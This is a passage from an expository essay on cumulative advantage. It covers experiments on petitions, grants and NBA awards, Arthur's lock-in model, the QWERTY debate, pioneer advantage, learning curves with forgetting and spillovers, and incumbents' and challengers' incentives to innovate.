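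The petition result was unclear, so van de Rijt and colleagues repeated the test in 2016 with 400 petitions of their own, all calling for higher taxes on the rich or on income. They started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Excluding people who signed several of the petitions, the four groups of 100 then attracted 47, 51, 62 and 81 signatures. This time the effect was statistically significant, though not when repeat signers were included. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more later signature. Almost twelve times as many initial signatures raised later signing by a factor of 1.7, which corresponds to a p of about 0.2. Each step up in initial signatures added more later signatures than the one before, so the numbers don't show diminishing returns within this range, but with so few signatures this pattern could be chance.

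The design let past success attract new signatures only through the number that visitors saw. None of the petitions had enough initial signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, and the initial signatures did not come from people who had found a petition and might pass it on to friends. Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore expect the combined feedback on a real petition to be stronger.

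Success can also change the person who receives it. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave awards to a random subset of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia contributors. The awards raised their productivity by 60% and made them six times more likely to receive further awards from others. Some of those later awards may well have been deserved. But when an award makes its recipient better, the improvement is a result of past success, so any lead it adds to is growing through feedback, just as it would through undeserved recognition.

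Experiments that hand out random gifts show that feedback exists, but not how much of the inequality on these sites is due to luck. National Geographic noted in its coverage of the 2014 study that, outside an experiment, early success may go to those who are slightly better, in which case feedback enlarges a real difference in quality.

### Grants and prizes in science

An applicant who just misses a funding line is probably about as good as one who just clears it, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the grant. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) made this comparison for a Dutch early-career programme and found that those just above the line went on to collect more than twice as much funding as those just below. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), this was partly because winners had more resources for further applications and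 partly because losers stopped competing. Reviewers add to the effect when they judge applicants by past achievements. As *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* points out, research that an earlier grant made possible then helps its author win the next one.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) isolated the effect of recognition by tracking citations to papers that scientists had published before becoming Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, a prestigious appointment in biomedicine. The appointment could not improve a paper already in print, so any rise in citations relative to similar papers by others had to come from the author's new status. They found a small, short-lived rise.

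Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that narrowly losing a grant can even help a scientist. They studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its R01 research grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The 561 who narrowly won and the 623 who narrowly missed were similar on all eleven characteristics that Wang and colleagues compared. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, against 13.3% of the winners' papers. A similar gap remained over the next five.

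The near-misses might have done better only because the weaker ones had dropped out. A year after the decision, the share of near-misses still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than the share of winners. To account for this, Wang and colleagues removed winners until both groups had shrunk equally, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. The near-misses still did better, even though this raised the winners' average by about as much as selective dropout could have raised that of the near-misses, assuming that rejection never keeps anyone in the system who would otherwise have left.

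Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the size of the remaining effect is uncertain. The simple comparison treats papers by the same scientist as independent, which makes it look more precise than it is. The estimates that use the funding line to isolate the effect have p-values of 0.041 for the chance of a highly cited paper, 0.046 for citations, and 0.098 for the number of highly cited papers per person. The advantage also holds only for those who stayed. If those who left are counted as producing no further highly cited papers, the two original groups perform about equally.

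Funding differed from citations. In the first five years, the near-misses received on average only $0.29 million less from the NIH than the winners. That is much less than the value of one grant, so many of them must soon have won others. In the next five years the difference disappeared. This result and the Dutch one can both hold, because Wang and colleagues mainly compared scientists who remained active, while the Dutch gap arose partly because losers stopped competing. A setback can widen the overall gap between winners and losers even if the losers who persist catch up.

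### Two readings of the same basketball awards

Without an experiment or a funding cutoff, researchers have to measure quality and test whether past success still predicts future success after accounting for it. Basketball should suit this test because the sport keeps detailed records of what players do. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), fans and coaches choose the players for each season's midseason All-Star game, and sports journalists select the 15 members of the All-NBA teams at the end of the season.

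In 2023, Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker concluded from NBA All-Star elections between 1983 and 2016 that voters favour players they have honoured before. In *And to Those Who Hath All-Star Nominations* (Contexts), Biegert illustrates this with Kobe Bryant, whom voters chose in 2016 although many players had better statistics. In *Status Ambiguity and Multiplicity in the Selection of NBA Awards* (2024), McMahan and Shor reproduced the analysis. They found serious errors in the data, including more than 1,000 player-seasons that never took place, and the effect became larger when they corrected them.

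Much of a raw correlation between past and later success can come from quality. An All-Star was 64 percentage points more likely than other players to be an All-Star the next year. Adjusting for performance, circumstances and earlier selections reduced the difference to 2.2 points, about a thirtieth of the raw figure. This is still a noticeable advantage, since only about 5% of players become All-Stars in a given year.

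McMahan and Shor then added more performance measures, which reduced but did not remove the effect of accumulated All-Star selections. For All-NBA teams, which they consider a purer reward for performance, accumulated selections had no effect. They concluded that All-Star voters also reward celebrity and an attractive style of play, and that doing so is legitimate rather than biased.

Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2026) replied in *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards* that this overlooked the most recent award, which made a difference in both contests. They also objected that some of the added measures covered the wrong part of the season, or even events after the vote, and they re-estimated the models. The table gives the estimated increase in a player's chance of selection, in percentage points.

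| Effect | Most recent award (McMahan and Shor) | Most recent award (Biegert and colleagues) | Each accumulated award (McMahan and Shor) | Each accumulated award (Biegert and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Star on later All-Star | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All-Star on All-NBA | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All-NBA on later All-NBA | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The only large difference is in the middle row, where Biegert and colleagues used the same season's All-Star game and McMahan and Shor used the previous season's. The two teams mostly disagree about how to interpret the results. In their rejoinder, *The Cultural and Symbolic Foundations of Status Hierarchies*, McMahan and Shor (2026) accept the point about timing and do not deny the effect of the most recent award. But they argue that the data cannot separate the effects of accumulated All-Star selections and celebrity, which neither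 team measured.

They seem to be right about that, but whether celebrity is a legitimate reason to vote for someone is a separate question from whether a lead compounds. Fame is part of the feedback if players gained it through earlier selections, but it is a lasting difference between players if they had it before joining the league or gained it through films. Biegert and colleagues' best evidence is probably their comparison of players just above and just below the cutoff in the All-Star vote, which found an advantage for those just above it.

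Whether accumulated awards matter determines how long a lucky selection lasts. Suppose that a player gets one undeserved All-NBA selection and only the most recent one counts. At one percentage point, this leads to 0.01 extra selections the next year and 0.0001 the year after, so the advantage dies out almost at once. In the All-Star vote, where accumulated selections also count, Biegert and colleagues' estimates imply about 0.06 extra selections over ten years. (These are averages over all players, most of whom have no realistic chance of selection, and the effect on a borderline star would be larger.)

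### From individuals to firms and states

The experimental gifts on Kickstarter and Change.org imply exponents of 0.2 to 0.3, far below the values near 1 that researchers have inferred from the growth of networks. Lasting differences in quality probably inflate the network estimates, while the experiments leave out some of the ways success leads to more success. The true strength of feedback in most settings may well lie between the two, but these studies are not enough to determine where.

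The website experiments also provide little evidence about long periods. They lasted weeks, and most projects and petitions attracted only a few supporters. The Dutch grants are the closest example of a lasting advantage from a small initial difference, but the winners gained money as well as recognition.

Besides recognition, a leading firm gains revenue, which it can spend on research, and experience, which can lower its costs. Neither depends on what strangers infer from a displayed number. DiMaggio and Garip, in *Network Effects and Social Inequality*, list several ways in which social networks can multiply differences between individuals, including network externalities, which make a product more useful as more people adopt it. The weak feedback in the petition experiment, where such externalities hardly exist, is therefore no reason to expect weak feedback in markets that have them,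 such as those for telephone networks or operating systems.

Songs don't respond to each other's success either, while a firm that falls behind can cut its price, copy the leader or merge with another rival. There is even less evidence for states, because there are few of them, researchers can't give one a head start at random, and those that lead usually also differ from the rest in size, institutions and natural resources. The role of dropping out probably carries over best. Both grant studies suggest that a narrow loss matters partly because some losers stop trying, and a firm that abandons a line of research after losing a contract gives the winner an advantage that neither quality nor the contract alone would have produced.

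## Increasing returns, learning and lock-in

An option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive or cheaper the more people have used or produced it. Network externalities and the lower costs that come with experience are both forms of increasing returns. Economists have long disagreed about whether increasing returns cause the early leader to win the market, and whether the winner can be the worse option.

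### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Arthur set out the standard model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It did not appear in a journal until 1989, after four other journals had rejected it, as Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns*.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Nobody owns either, so nobody can cut their price or promote them. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose one technology and keep it. There are two equally common types of adopter, who arrive in random order. Other things being equal, R-types prefer A and S-types prefer B. An adopter's payoff from a technology also depends on how many people have already chosen it, n_A for A and n_B for B.

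| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (a_R > b_R) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type (b_S > a_S) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The constants r and s are the value that each earlier adopter adds. Later adopters don't affect the payoff, so nobody has to guess what others will do.

Let d be A's lead in adopters, n_A − n_B. An S-type gives up B when a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B, and an R-type gives up A in the opposite case. Rearranging gives two thresholds:

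S-types switch to A when d > (b_S − a_S)/s

R-types switch to B when d < −(a_R − b_R)/r

Each threshold is the strength of a type's preference divided by the returns per adopter. Between the thresholds, everyone follows their own taste, so d follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability at each arrival. Beyond a threshold, both types choose the technology that is ahead, and its lead can only grow. The thresholds are therefore absorbing barriers, and the walk is certain to reach one eventually, which locks in the market.

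This feedback differs from that in Pólya's urn, where each added ball raises its colour's odds in the next draw. In Arthur's model, a lead inside the barriers only brings the barrier closer, without making the next adopter more likely to choose the leading technology.

### What a head start is worth

If both types value their favourite at 5 more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to an option's value, the barriers lie at about +50 and −50.

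A's chance of winning from a lead of d is the average of its chances from d − 1 and d + 1, because the next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. The chance therefore rises linearly from 0 at −50 to 1 at +50, so it equals (d + 50)/100. It is 0.50 from an even start, and a head start of 10 adopters raises it to 0.60. The average number of arrivals before lock-in is the product of the distances to the two barriers, which is 50 × 50 = 2,500 from an even start and 60 × 40 = 2,400 from a lead of 10.

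After 2,500 arrivals, a lead of 50 means 1,275 adopters against 1,225, or 51% of the market. An observer would probably call this a tie, but the market is already locked in, and every later arrival adopts the leader. After another 2,500 arrivals, the leader has 3,775 adopters and the loser still has 1,225, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.04 to 3.1.

If each earlier adopter adds only 0.01, the barriers lie at about ±500, lock-in takes 250,000 adopters on average, and the same head start of 10 gives a chance of only 0.51. Weaker returns therefore reduce the effect of a head start but increase the effect of a small difference in popularity. When the two types are unequal in number, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A's chance as 1/(1 + q^N), with barriers at ±N, an even start and q S-types per R-type. The last column of the table applies this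 formula to a market in which 51% of arrivals are R-types. The paper's formula for equal numbers mistakenly gives B's chance instead of A's.

| Value added per adopter | Barriers | Average adopters before lock-in | A's chance with a head start of 10 | A's chance with 51% R-types and no head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ±25 | 625 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | ±50 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | ±100 | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
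| 0.01 | ±500 | 250,000 | 0.51 | almost 1 |

The averages in the third column are for equal numbers of both types and no head start. With strong returns, the market locks in after too few arrivals for the 51% majority to have much effect. With weak returns, the majority's preferred technology almost always wins, because the majority's influence adds up over many arrivals (about 25,000 when the barriers are at ±500), while random variation in who arrives largely cancels out.

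Reversing a lock-in gets more expensive the longer one waits. When A leads by 100 in the example with returns of 0.1, an S-type who chooses A gains 10 from its larger following and loses 5 in taste, for a net gain of 5. A subsidy for B of less than 5 per adopter therefore has no effect. A subsidy between 5 and 15 wins back the S-types, so both A and B gain adopters again, and one above 15 leads everyone to choose B. Each further adopter of A raises both thresholds by 0.1. Arthur compares such a policy to a razor's edge because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one drives out the leader.

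### When returns do not keep rising

Under constant returns, where r and s are zero, there are no barriers, so R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. A lead of 10 stays at 10 on average as the market grows, so the shares approach an even split and the ratio between them decays towards one.

With diminishing returns, the barriers reflect the walk instead of absorbing it. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites are used up. If each earlier adopter of a technology lowers its payoff by 0.1, R-types switch to B once A leads by more than 50 adopters, so the lead can hardly grow further. With 10,000 adopters, neither technology can have much more than 50.25% of the market.

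Bounded returns rise for a while and then level off. If they stop rising after 40 adopters, their total value is 4, which never outweighs a taste margin of 5, and both technologies survive. If they stop rising after 200 adopters, lock-in is possible, but only if one technology gets 50 ahead while the other still has fewer than 150. This must happen within at most about 350 arrivals, and the chance that it does is about 1.5%. Whether increasing returns lead to lock-in thus depends on how long they last compared with how long a decisive lead takes to arise by chance. Many real advantages probably do run out. For example, a telephone network that already has 90% of a country's population gains little from the next subscriber.

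### How a worse technology could win

So far neither technology is better, since the two types of adopter disagree. Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters have the same tastes but payoffs rise faster for one technology. Puffert, an economic historian who has surveyed the debate and largely defends path dependence, reproduces Arthur's numbers. Technology A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3.

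The first arrival chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next, so nobody chooses B. Yet if 100 people adopt, their payoffs total about 1,500 with A and 1,900 with B. Each person chose correctly for themselves, but the group ended up with less, even without bad luck, because early adopters didn't take account of what their choice was worth to later ones.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that somebody could profit from preventing this. A company that owned B would have to pay the first adopter 6 to choose it over A, the next 5.7, and so on, for a total of 63 by the time B had 20 adopters and was worth as much to adopters as A. The company could then raise its price as B became more attractive, and collect up to about 950 from the next 80 adopters. It would collect less if A also had an owner who fought back, but B's owner has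 more to gain, so it could afford to spend more. Liebowitz and Margolis note that landlords do something similar when they offer early tenants cheap leases in a district they expect to grow.

The objection has force where somebody owns the better technology and can foresee its payoffs. Arthur had explicitly excluded ownership, which is possible in some real cases, such as a video format, but not in others, such as the practice of driving on the left. Timing also matters, because once 50 people have adopted A, winning the next adopters for B costs 207 instead of 63.

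### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous alleged case is the typewriter keyboard. In David's (1985) account, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs had no typebars to jam. One used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The industry was nevertheless moving to QWERTY by the mid-1890s, and over the next decade the makers of the rival machines began to offer it too.

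David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to three conditions. First, the typist's skill had to match the keyboard. Second, a layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, because employers could find trained typists and typists could find jobs. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could cheaply change the keys, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Touch typing developed in the late 1880s on Remington's layout, which gave QWERTY a small lead at the right time.

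David also called QWERTY the wrong system. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments showed that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they described problems with a Navy study that compared it with Dvorak's keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and improved by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute, in 83 hours. Eighteen others had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's progress from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured improvement on QWERTY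 by almost half. Nobody knows how the Navy chose the typists. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, ran the experiment, according to a later keyboard researcher.

Puffert reports that ergonomic studies found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6% at most. At 5%, a typist saves just under three minutes an hour. If retraining took 83 hours, as in the Navy study, she would need about 1,740 hours of typing to recover that time, or nearly a year of full-time work.

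That seems to settle whether there was a dramatic loss, but not why QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis mostly attacked the popular story that a single typing contest in 1888 decided the matter, and did not address David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were all highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. If so, QWERTY might have won without a head start. But an early lead can also decide a contest between two equally good keyboards, so evidence about quality cannot by itself show that the lead was unimportant.

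Railway gauge is perhaps a better example than keyboard layout, because the mechanism is clear without typing tests. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle, where he had worked. Puffert writes that engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. But a new line gains from matching the lines it connects to, and more than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge.

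### Three degrees of path dependence

A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on its history. Arthur's model is path dependent under increasing returns, because the order in which adopters arrive decides which technology wins. Under constant or diminishing returns it is path independent, because the market ends up evenly divided whatever the order. In a commentary on Arthur's paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. Two runs of Arthur's model can start identically and end differently because adopters arrive in a different order.

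Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees according to the harm it does:

- First-degree: early events have lasting effects, but the outcome is as good as any other.
- Second-degree: the outcome turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it mattered.
- Third-degree: people knew of a better option that they could have reached at a worthwhile cost, and still failed to reach it.

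Liebowitz and Margolis consider only third-degree path dependence a market failure, and they expect it to be rare because it requires people to pass up a profit they know about. On this view, staying with an old standard is efficient if switching to a better one costs more than it gains.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) replied that these degrees classify outcomes, while path dependence is a property of the process. He uses "lock-in" for any state, good or bad, that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. He argues that the third-degree case is almost impossible by construction, since it assumes that nobody takes a net gain available to everyone after all costs. It is more useful to ask whether the switching costs were avoidable earlier. A society that spends heavily on patching old software before the year 2000 may be acting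 efficiently then, while still paying for an earlier choice that it could have made differently. David also notes that governments can sometimes bring about a change that private bargaining cannot.

Much of the dispute over lock-in is about markets and regulation rather than how leads grow or shrink. Puffert observes that the owners of two competing standards care which one wins even if buyers would be equally well off with either. A head start can matter even under first-degree path dependence, where early events affect the outcome without making it inefficient.

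### How often pioneers keep their lead

Video recorders, which Liebowitz and Margolis examined at length, show how a head start can fail. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA introduced machines that used the rival VHS format. They recorded for four hours, compared with two for the latest Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Each side soon copied the other's improvements and price cuts, but the larger VHS cassette always held more tape. Buyers preferred the later format, and Sony had not yet sold enough machines to make them hesitate to choose it.

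For a long time, pioneers seemed to have an advantage. In surveys where businesses reported their own histories, firms that said they had been first into a market had an average share of around 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that these surveys covered only firms that still existed and let successful firms describe themselves as pioneers after people had forgotten the real one. Procter & Gamble's Pampers, for example, came to be seen as the first disposable nappy, though Chux had been on sale since the 1930s.

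Leaving failed firms out of a survey can make an advantage appear where none exists. If half of all pioneers fail and the rest hold 20% of their markets, the average share is 20% among survivors but 10% among all pioneers.

Golder and Tellis searched contemporary publications for the histories of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10%, and that only 11% still led their category. The firms that led during a category's early growth did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

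This counts against the idea that being first is decisive, but it fits Arthur's model reasonably well. A pioneer in a tiny market may have every customer and still be far from the barrier. What matters is the lead a firm holds when adopters start to arrive in large numbers. It is unclear from the figures how much the early leaders then benefited from leading and how much from having better products, more money or lower prices. The same difficulty arises with scientists and basketball players.

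### Learning curves

Experience can also reward a leader on the cost side, without any effect on what buyers want. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number built. The usual form of the learning curve is

c(n) = c₁·n^(−b)

where c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, c₁ that of the first, and b the steepness of the curve. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls when cumulative output doubles, 1 − 2^(−b). A rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20.

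A firm with twice its rival's cumulative output therefore has 20% lower costs, however much the two have produced. But the learning curve alone doesn't preserve this advantage. If the leader has made 200 units and the follower 100, and each makes another 100 a year, then after nine years they will have made 1,100 and 1,000, and the leader's cost advantage will have fallen to 3%.

For the ratio lead to compound, lower costs must bring in enough extra sales. Let both firms set prices in proportion to their costs, and let ε be the percentage by which the leader's sales rise relative to the follower's for each 1% by which its relative price falls. If the leader has x times the follower's experience, its costs are lower by a factor of x^b and its sales are higher by a factor of x^(bε). In the growth law this gives a feedback exponent of

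p = b·ε

At a learning rate of 20%, p exceeds 1 only if ε is above 3.1. Buyers of identical memory chips may well be that sensitive to price, but buyers who have strong brand preferences or would have to retrain their staff to switch may not be. At a learning rate of 10%, ε would have to exceed 6.6.

### When the leader is more likely to win the next sale

Real firms don't price in proportion to cost. A firm that knows each sale will make the next unit cheaper may sell at a loss to gain experience, and its rival may do the same. Cabral and Riordan's *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994) analyses a market in which two firms with different products compete for one buyer after another. Each sale moves the winner down its learning curve until it reaches the bottom and its costs stop falling.

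They proved that such a market has increasing dominance, meaning that the firm ahead is more likely to win the next sale, if firms care either very little or almost fully about future profits. When only the present sale counts, the leader wins more often because its costs are lower. When future profits count almost as much as present ones, the leader wins more often because two level firms compete harder on price than a leader and a distant follower do. The leader therefore gains more from pulling away than the follower gains from catching up, and is willing to charge less to make the sale. Between these extremes the result can fail, because a follower trying to gain experience may cut its price enough to cancel the leader's cost advantage.

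Increasing dominance can hold even when the leader's ratio lead decays. Suppose two firms care only about the present sale. The leader has sold twice as much as the follower, and their costs are $80 and $100. The buyer's preference between the products is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 in the leader's favour to $50 in the follower's. The best prices are then about $137 and $143, so the leader passes on only a third of its cost advantage. It wins the sale with a probability of 57%, so increasing dominance holds. But this makes it only 1.3 times as likely to win as the follower, while it has sold twice as much so far. Its lead in units therefore grows on average while its ratio lead decays, with a feedback exponent of about 0.4.

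In Cabral and Riordan's model, dominance is also temporary unless the follower leaves the market. Some buyers always prefer the follower's product, so the follower eventually reaches the bottom of the learning curve too, and the two firms then have equal costs.

### What forgetting does

Firms also lose experience as trained workers leave and routines fall out of use. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each plane fell at first, as the learning curve predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard could explain this by letting the firm's stock of experience shrink by about 4% a month, or 39% a year. Allowing for forgetting raised the estimated learning rate to roughly a third or more, well above the traditional 20% for aircraft, which combined the two effects. Only part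 of the experience carried over when Lockheed switched to a new version of the plane.

At that rate, half of a head start in experience disappears in 17 months unless current production replaces it. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite, 2010) showed that forgetting can nevertheless help the leader. In its model, two firms compete for each sale, as in Cabral and Riordan's, but each may also lose know-how in any period. Without forgetting, both eventually reach the bottom of the learning curve. With moderate forgetting, a leader that wins most sales maintains its know-how while its rival's decays, so the rival may never get there. Winning a sale then also denies the rival practice, which can make price wars fiercer. If forgetting is very fast, neither firm gets far down the curve, and there is little lead to defend.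 For some rates of learning and forgetting, the model has several equilibria, so the same costs and demand can produce either lasting dominance by one firm or two fairly equal firms.

The growth law with p = b·ε helps to explain why forgetting can benefit the leader when p is above 1 and the follower when p is below 1. If both firms lose the same percentage of their experience each year, the loss cancels out of the ratio between them, so it affects how fast the ratio changes but not whether it rises or falls. Without forgetting, experience accumulates and each new sale matters less, so at p = 1.5 each doubling of a small percentage lead requires total experience to grow fourfold. With forgetting at Benkard's rate and steady total sales, total experience stops growing and new sales continue to matter, so the same lead doubles about every 2.8 years. At p = 0.5, it halves every 2.8 years.

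### Learning from rivals

A follower can also benefit from the leader's experience by hiring its engineers, taking apart its products or buying from the same equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured these spillovers for seven generations of DRAM memory chips between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate averaged 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from an additional chip of its own as from one made by another firm.

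A firm learns a third as much from a rival's chip as from its own, but it usually has several rivals and learns from all of them. Suppose a leader has made 300 million chips and each of four followers has made 100 million. Counting rivals' chips at one third, the leader has experience worth 433 million chips and each follower has experience worth 300 million, two thirds of which comes from others. The leader then has 1.44 times as much experience as a follower instead of 3 times, and its cost advantage is 11% instead of 30%.

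Spillovers also weaken the feedback. Among five firms of nearly equal size, a small percentage lead in output becomes a lead in experience only two sevenths as large, and the feedback exponent falls in the same proportion. At a learning rate of 20%, ε would have to be about 11 instead of 3.1 for the lead to compound.

Irwin and Klenow found that learning spillovers were just as strong between firms in different countries as within one country, so a government that subsidised its own chip makers would also have helped foreign ones learn. They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. A new generation arrived every few years, and a firm that had dominated the previous one started at nearly the same point on the learning curve as its rivals.

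## Why incumbents and challengers invest differently in innovation

Who leads in a new generation of technology depends partly on who invests more in developing it, the incumbent already earning profits in the market or a challenger from outside. Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (published in English in 1934) describes founders of new firms who introduce innovations and displace the old firms. His *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) instead describes large firms that have turned innovation into routine work for teams of specialists.

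Later economists reduced the two pictures to one question: who gains more from the next innovation? A firm's gain is the profit it can expect if it innovates, less the profit it can expect if it doesn't. Suppose that an incumbent and a challenger could both develop a new technology, with these yearly profits in millions of dollars:

| Who gets the new technology | Incumbent's profit | Challenger's profit |
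|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 16 | 0 |
| The challenger | 3 | 9 |

### The profits an incumbent would displace

If no challenger threatens the incumbent, the new technology would raise the incumbent's profit from 10 to 16 a year, a gain of 6. The challenger earns nothing now, so it would gain 9. If the research costs the equivalent of 8 a year, only the challenger has reason to do it, although the incumbent would earn more in total with the technology. The replacement effect is the incumbent's weaker motive to innovate because the new product displaces profits it already earns.

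The argument goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1962. According to Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), Arrow considered an invention that lowers production costs and belongs to its inventor forever. He compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry that earns nothing from the old technology, and showed that the competitive firm always gains more from the invention. But Arrow's monopolist faces no competition even for the new technology. The figure of 6 therefore depends on the assumption that nobody else will innovate if the incumbent doesn't.

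The result is also less certain for new products than for cheaper ways to make old ones. An incumbent can sometimes sell both the old and new products and charge different customers different prices. If that raised its profit from 16 to 20, it would gain 10, more than the challenger's 9.

Size can favour the incumbent too. A process that saves $1 per unit is worth $1 million a year to a firm that makes a million units, and $100,000 to one that makes 100,000, unless the smaller firm can license it to others. Gilbert's review of the empirical studies found moderate evidence that large firms profit more from such process improvements, but little evidence that monopoly encourages new products.

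### The losses an incumbent would avoid

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the incumbent is safe from entry. In their model, both firms bid for a patent on the new technology, and the one that spends more on research is certain to win it. If the incumbent loses, its profit falls to 3, so winning is worth 16 − 3 = 13. The challenger still gains only 9, so the incumbent can outbid it and remain a monopolist.

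An incumbent has a stronger motive to innovate than a challenger because a monopoly earns more than two competitors together, which is called the efficiency effect. For example, one firm with both technologies might earn 16, while two competing firms would earn only 3 + 9 = 12 because competition would pass the other 4 to customers.

The incumbent has to spend about 9 a year to beat the challenger, which leaves it with 7. That is more than the 3 it would get by losing but less than the 10 it earned before, so it would have been better off if nobody could develop the technology.

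The two comparisons give different results because they use different baselines. The incumbent gains 6 if it would otherwise have kept its 10, and 13 if it would otherwise have dropped to 3.

Preemption, which means innovating first to keep a rival out, becomes much harder when there is more than one way into the market. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) considered several patents, any one of which would let the challenger in. With two such patents and the profits above, the incumbent would have to spend 18 to outbid the challenger for both but would protect only 13, so it would do better to let the challenger in.

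Preemption is also harder to organise when several incumbents share the market. Each gets only part of the benefit of keeping a newcomer out, and each would rather another paid for it. Vickers found that a newcomer may then have the stronger motive to win the patent. In his model, the incumbents have reason to respond with a joint venture only if the patent doesn't offer a major cost improvement.

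When the firms already in a market differ in efficiency, the strength of competition between them affects which one bids most for an innovation. Gilbert reports a result by the economist Jan Boone that the most efficient firm bids most for a better process when competition is aggressive, while the least efficient firm bids most when competition is weak. This is probably partly because a laggard that catches up with an aggressive rival mainly sets off a price war, and so gains little. Fierce competition in the product market can therefore help a leader extend its advantage.

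### Drastic innovations

An innovation is drastic if the old technology does not limit what the innovation's owner can earn. For a cheaper production process, this means that the owner's monopoly price is below the cost of producing with the old method. For example, if the old method costs $100 per unit and the owner of the new one would charge $90 even without competitors, firms using the old method cannot match that price without losing money.

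In the example, a drastic innovation would give the challenger the full 16 and leave the incumbent with nothing. Winning is then worth 16 to each firm in the bidding model. The efficiency effect disappears because the market will have a single profitable firm whoever wins. The replacement effect remains, since the incumbent still gains only 6 if no rival would otherwise innovate.

### When the date of discovery is uncertain

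In the bidding model, the incumbent can be sure of winning, but real research spending buys only a chance of success. The economist Jennifer Reinganum included this uncertainty in a model that she published in 1983 and defended in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984). Each firm chooses how much to spend on raising its chance of discovery per unit of time, and the incumbent keeps earning its current profit until one of them succeeds.

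This brings back the replacement effect. If the incumbent spends a little less, it is less likely to win but can expect to keep earning 10 a year for longer. The challenger has no such income to prolong. Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger if the innovation is drastic, and also for some non-drastic innovations.

The example shows when each effect wins. Suppose that both firms make the same effort, which gives each a chance x per year of making the discovery, and that the interest rate is r. In the version of Reinganum's model that Vickers sets out, their incentives for further effort are then in the proportion

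incumbent : challenger = (13x + 6r) : (9x + 9r)

The incumbent's two possible gains both appear here. The 13 counts in proportion to x, the rate at which the challenger would otherwise end the incumbent's monopoly. The 6 counts in proportion to r, which measures how much a delay costs. The incumbent has the stronger incentive if

4x > 3r

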